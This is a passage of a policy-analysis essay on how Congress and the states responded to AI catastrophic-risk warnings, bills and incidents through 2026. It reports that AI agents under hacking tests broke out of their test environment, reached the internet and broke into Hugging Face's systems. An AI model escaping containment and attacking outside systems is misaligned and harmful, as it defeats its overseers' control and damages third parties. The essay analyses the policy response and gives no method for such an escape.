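Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this argument into two premises. The first is that discussion of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but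 the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They accept that some trade-offs are possible, since removing biased material from training data might reduce a present harm without reducing the risk of extinction.

Their evidence is mostly examples, and one author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk. But an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi is consistent with their conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants who read about existential risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophes without becoming less concerned about present harms.

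That result cannot settle the question for legislatures, because a person can worry about both superintelligence and fraud, but a committee cannot use the same afternoon for a hearing on each. A better test would track how much hearing time, staff and money each subject got as discussion of extinction increased.

The available record suggests that present harms stayed on the agenda. Two of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, and only one of Schumer's nine forums was explicitly about doomsday scenarios. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It passed no comparable law on catastrophic risks. These examples cannot rule out that Congress would have done more about bias or privacy if the extinction debate had never started.

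### From attention to laws

States acted before Congress did. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that it could burden the state's AI companies and that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He signed several bills on deepfakes around the same time.

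Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. Like SB 53, it requires safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

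The laws in California and New York mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, as did the chemical disclosure law that followed the Bhopal disaster. Disclosure requirements were easier to pass than SB 1047, and Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. The warnings of 2023 probably helped, since legislators were unlikely to ask for plans against catastrophe unless someone had told them one was possible. But the hearings, campaigns and new models of those three years overlapped too much to tell which of them produced the laws.

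Congress found it easier to block limits on state AI regulation than to agree on federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from the budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Senators had many reasons, including states' rights and the protection of children and musicians, so the vote does not show how many of them were worried about superintelligence.

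By the spring of 2026, members of Congress could hear about frontier AI from people with very different aims. ControlAI had briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025 and was asking for a global ban on superintelligence. In April, House members tried out models without safeguards at a closed session, and Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI. AI companies were briefing committees on their models' hacking abilities. A member who became concerned that spring could have been responding to any of these, or to the models themselves. By mid-2026, Congress still had not passed a law setting safety rules for frontier AI.

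## Congress and the AI incidents of July to December 2026

Campaigners had warned Congress about frontier AI for three years before they had a serious incident to point to. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Hundreds of agents worked together on the attack. A few members of Congress introduced bills within two weeks, but general alarm did not follow until a researcher resigned in September.

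### Eight weeks from breach to alarm

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The breach ends | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | 8 |
| 23 July | House members introduce two bills on frontier AI | 10 |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish an open letter | 15 |
| 26 August | Investigators publish their reports on the breach | 44 |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | 57 |
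| 9 to 11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | 58 to 60 |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development | 61 |
| 14 September | Congress returns from recess | 63 |

Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology may kill everyone before the decade ends. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a new federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

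Neither report gives a comparable figure for August, so the size of the increase is unknown. If "dozens" means about 60, roughly one member in nine had spoken up. Interviews are the best evidence of how little most members had cared before. Lawmakers and aides in both parties told Sanger and Volz, for *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, that until that week many members had noticed AI only because voters disliked data centres.

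The date of Congress's response depends on whether one counts bills or public statements. Members introduced the two main House bills in July, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The increase in September was mostly in public statements, which take much less work than a bill and commit a member to less.

### Why members reacted in September

The August recess can explain a shortage of hearings that month much better than a shortage of statements. Members cannot hold hearings or vote while they are away, but they can still comment publicly. The Indian Express notes that the House was still in recess when Coxon resigned. Members reacted anyway, often on social media, which they could also have used in August.

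The timing fits Coxon's resignation far better. He had given up money to speak, which made him harder to dismiss as a salesman or a professional campaigner. Colleagues still at Anthropic then agreed with him in public, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's message was not new, but it came from someone who had just left a leading AI company. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, but that overlooks Yoshua Bengio's Senate testimony in 2023 and the extinction statement that he and Geoffrey Hinton signed that year.

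Coxon's resignation alone would probably not have been enough to get Congress's attention. Other safety researchers had already left their companies over similar concerns. But by September, members knew that AI agents had broken into a real company, and Anthropic had reported a similar scare. More than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down and the government to step in. James Hansen's climate testimony made the front page only when he gave it during a heatwave, and these events may have helped Coxon in a similar way.

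Earlier briefings are the hardest explanation to test, because selection bias would distort any simple comparison of briefed and unbriefed members. ControlAI had briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025, and House members had tried models without safeguards in April. These sessions did not cause the alarm in September, but they may have made some members quicker to believe Coxon or better prepared to offer a proposal.

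Two of the industry's allies, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about extinction and give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Even if he had help, coordination would explain the timing of the warning but not why so many legislators took it seriously, since campaigners had been coordinating for years without this result.

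The resignation probably set the timing, while the summer's incidents made members more receptive. The election, eight weeks away when Coxon quit, may also have helped. These conclusions rest only on the order of events and on what people told reporters.

Better data could separate these explanations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) compiles dated statements by members about the technology investigations they plan. A similar record of every member's posts, speeches and press releases on AI, starting in June, would show whether attention rose a little after each incident or jumped on 9 September. If the recess suppressed attention to AI, members should also have said less about other subjects in August. Statements that mention only Coxon would suggest that members were responding to the resignation, while mentions of Hugging Face would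 suggest the breach. To test the effect of briefings, researchers would need the date of each briefing and each member's earlier record on AI. They could then compare briefed members with unbriefed members who had shown the same interest in AI before the briefing.

### A closed briefing, a demand and an investigation

On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a private one-hour briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, to be held on 16 September. The three scheduled speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

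Unlike most earlier briefings on extinction, this one included a speaker, Cotra, who could describe something that AI agents had already done. But the names of the senators who attended were not announced, so nobody can trace a senator's later position to the briefing. Senators who accepted an invitation from Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, were also unlikely to be typical of the Senate. To measure the briefing's effect, Sanders would have needed a list of who came and a record of what they and their absent colleagues had supported beforehand.

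Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, made a more formal request on 14 September, demanding a classified briefing for all senators on how the government tests frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Such a briefing would have reached senators who were not already worried. Schumer also used the demand to accuse the Trump administration of "looking the other way", so it doubled as campaign material.

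Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the breach through a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions, due by 1 October (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). He called the test that led to the attack, and OpenAI's reported failure to contain it, "reckless". Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired AI hearings with Hawley in 2023, wrote to Altman separately. Both men had proposed licensing AI developers that year, so the breach gave existing critics a specific incident to investigate.

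Other members asked the president to act. House Democrats circulated a letter by Yassamin Ansari of Arizona that asked Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, 2026). Ten days later Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, pressed the White House for more oversight and warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electricity grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026).

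The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. A warning of extinction can therefore put off some of the legislators it is meant to alarm.

### The competing bills

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down | Introduced on 23 July; still in committee in late November |
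| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin (Republicans), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from large developers | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan began rewriting it in November |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) | Have developers test models with government experts | No published text in mid-September |
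| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI | Sanders was still arguing for a ban in December |
| Company-run kill switch | John Kennedy (Republican) | Make companies able to shut down their own systems | Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September |

None of these had become law by early December, and most of the work on them began before the September alarm. LaCasse reports that sources told the news outlet Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the Senate bill on catastrophic risks. But Thune, the Republican majority leader, had already described that bill to Reuters in July, so the resignation may have sped up the negotiations but cannot have started them.

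The Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to write a law around a new kind of accident. Under the terms described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, are offered to others, and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have covered the event that brought it to public attention.

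Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably written much of it already, which would explain the poor fit. Writing it early would also follow Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready before the problem arrives. Lieu had been sceptical of strict rules in 2024, but by September 2026 he was telling CNN that people had to be able to turn off AI systems that "go rogue".

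Obernolte's position had also shifted since 2024, when he mocked fears of an "army of evil robots". His FRONTIER Act would base its requirements on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The main dispute over the bill was about pre-emption, which had also held up the oil spill law for years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

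Companies would spend less complying with one national rule than with fifty state rules. Supporters of the state laws worry that Congress will replace them with something weaker and then lose interest. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that would set a federal minimum and let states go further. It would also require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

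Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as stricter than voluntary testing but limited in when it allows shutdowns. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws, so it did not resolve the dispute between Obernolte and Trahan.

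### The case against acting quickly

President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, but worried that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win the race with China. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China and threaten every American. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Johnson wanted lawmakers to avoid panic, meet the leading executives and treat AI as they had earlier technologies.

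Johnson's concern about haste was reasonable. The Senate's main bill had no published text, and the Kill Switch Act would probably have missed the breach. A law passed in four days might have left out tests inside AI companies, where this incident began, while leading voters to think Congress had dealt with the problem.

The argument about China is weaker when used against every kind of rule, because requiring a few rich companies to report incidents would slow them much less than a ban on superintelligence would. Trump said that America was leading China "by a pretty good period", and a country with a comfortable lead has more time for safety tests. If the lead is small, his objection is stronger, but companies are also more tempted to skip those tests. He had previously supported kill switches, which suggests that he objected to burdensome rules, not to every safeguard.

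Waiting is also riskier with AI than with earlier technologies, whose makers usually could not release a much more powerful version every few months. The AI scholar Ben Buchanan told Sanger and Volz that with a technology improving this fast, governments can respond only "too early or too late". That is too simple, because an early rule on incident reports is much easier to revise than an early ban on a technology.

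### Why no law passed before the election

When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the 3 November election. To become law, a bill would have had to get through committee, pass both chambers in the same form, and get the president's signature. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible" (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). He chose unanimous consent for his own bill because it avoids most Senate procedure, although a single senator can block the bill.

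More time might not have helped much, because the two parties' leaders did not agree on any bill. Luna disagreed with Johnson about a special session. Democrats disagreed about whether to ban superintelligence or require safety reviews and reports. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had described a similar split between compromise and sweeping regulation. Responsibility for AI was also spread across separate committees for security, jobs, energy and consumer protection.

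House Republican leaders, who controlled what reached the floor, chose a bill on data centres. By late September a weak measure on electricity costs was the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the election, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Electricity costs had already made data centres a campaign issue, so members could vote on something voters had been asking them about.

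The White House was also an obstacle, even without a formal veto. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared "getting ahead of the president". He had seen officials change or drop a possible policy after technology executives called Trump to complain about it. His account is about the administration, not Congress, but Republican members also had reason to avoid annoying a president who controlled their party.

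Democrats also had less reason to hurry. Many told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. If they expected to write a law on their own terms in four months, they would give something up by accepting a compromise in September.

### The accord and California's audit laws

Early in the summer, Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day safety review before release. The order did not apply to open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In August, the administration shared details of the review with a handful of companies, and more than two dozen advocacy groups from the left and the right asked it to publish those details.

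On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that its measures were largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but that it left open the possibility of regulation. Trump called this "self-policing". The accord may have made a law seem less urgent, much as BP's $20 billion claims fund probably did in 2010. It also made it harder for the six companies to argue that outside audits were unworkable, which could help those who want to make the measures mandatory.

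In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing around the time of Coxon's resignation. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to stop anyone outside it from selling audits. The legislature had passed both before Coxon resigned, so the alarm in September can at most have affected Newsom's decision to sign. Neither law includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI supported the auditing rules, which create a profession of AI auditors and a timetable but leave the companies free to keep developing their models.

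### AI in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and flipped six governorships. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction would have given the same answer. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were worried about bills. In polls about AI alone, 64 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC in September that it was developing too fast, and 66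 per cent of registered voters in another survey in October wanted more regulation. Neither figure measures how many people would change their vote over AI.

The party out of the White House usually gains seats in a midterm election, so the result does not show that Republicans lost their majority because of AI. Campaigners still claimed a mandate. Two days after the vote, more than 50 groups asked Schumer and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to keep allies of the technology companies from chairing important committees. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that AI came up in an estimated 40 per cent of congressional races.

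AI companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections. Hindustan Times reported in September that their political groups generally backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. A group that backs candidates who would have won anyway can report a high win rate without changing any results. It may still earn those legislators' gratitude, as the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices suggests, so the money could have more influence in 2027 than it did on election day.

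The new majorities cannot pass a safety law alone. If all 56 Democratic senators supported a bill, they would still need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone voted. The National Law Review therefore expects more hearings and investigations than laws, at least without another major incident. Democrats who were about to lead House committees had already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

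### Rival plans for the new Congress

House Republicans tried to act before they lost their majority. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte hoped to pass a bill from the summer by 3 January, when the new Congress begins. The bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the same few weeks. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he would have more influence over the agenda in January.

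Democrats also disagreed about who should write the main law. Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois wanted a select committee on AI in the House, and Jeffries had not ruled it out. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because they would lose control of part of the subject. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee and asked the candidates for Democratic leader to have a plan for AI regulation on their first day. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for leader, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others made "no sense".

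Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint committee on the grounds that the danger from automated AI research is urgent. A new panel could also bring together scattered expertise, and members who trusted it could rely on its judgment. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee because it would save other offices from having to learn the subject. But earlier working groups on AI produced road maps and very few laws. If the panel could not send bills to the floor, its proposals would still need approval from the committees that had resisted its creation.

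Schumer defeated Van Hollen on 1 December and had not said whether he wanted a separate committee. In November, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran started a House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members. It plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus has no formal power over bills, but the one for which Zelizer wrote his briefings had none either.

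Sanders told the Senate in the first week of December that AI development should be considered a national emergency. The same week, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. AP found no consensus in Congress on what a safety law should contain or on whether it should override state laws.

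### Chip controls in the defence bill

The AI measures closest to becoming law that December concerned exports to China. Members of both parties demanded tighter controls on chip sales.

They had bills ready. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January, as Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, notes. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put that bill and two others into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes what they would do:

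- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips that they send abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chip-making equipment.

Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill. The scandal probably weakened their position, but the bills had been in progress for months, so it does not fully explain why they advanced.

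These bills would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which an American company caused with its own model. They advanced because members who worried about losing to China and members who worried about AI itself could both vote for them. Both groups could also support a bill on construction permits that would protect households from some of the energy costs of data centres, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November. Attention to AI was leading to votes on subjects where members already knew what their constituents or the defence committees wanted.

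### How the breach compares with earlier accidents

The breach was sudden and unusual, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, but it did little visible harm. It can be scored against the conditions that helped earlier accidents lead to laws.

| Condition | The AI incidents of 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal is ready | There were several bills, but no version that both parties' leaders supported | Partly |
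| People can see the harm | Agents broke into a company's computers, which leaves little to photograph | No |
| Organised groups explain what would have prevented it | Dozens of groups were asking for audits, reporting rules or a pause | Yes |
| There is a culprit | OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible | Yes |
| Both parties could accept a remedy | Members of both parties sponsored bills, but their leaders disagreed about acting | Partly |
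| The president wants a law | Trump preferred a voluntary accord | No |
| Congress has time | The breach came 16 weeks before an election | No |

The most serious weakness was probably the lack of visible harm. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the AI companies had disclosed by November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Members of Congress therefore had to judge the breach by what it might lead to, as they had with Three Mile Island, and people who had already disagreed about the danger could keep disagreeing. Coxon's resignation provided a person to focus on and a quotation, but no further evidence of harm.

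Having a company to blame also helped less than it had after the Exxon Valdez spill. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, so members had to work out whether the rules it wanted were strict enough, rather than simply vote against the company.

It is too early to call the episode a failure. Congress passed the oil spill law about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and a law on frontier AI that took as long would pass in December 2027. The oil spill bill passed within a single Congress, but any AI bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
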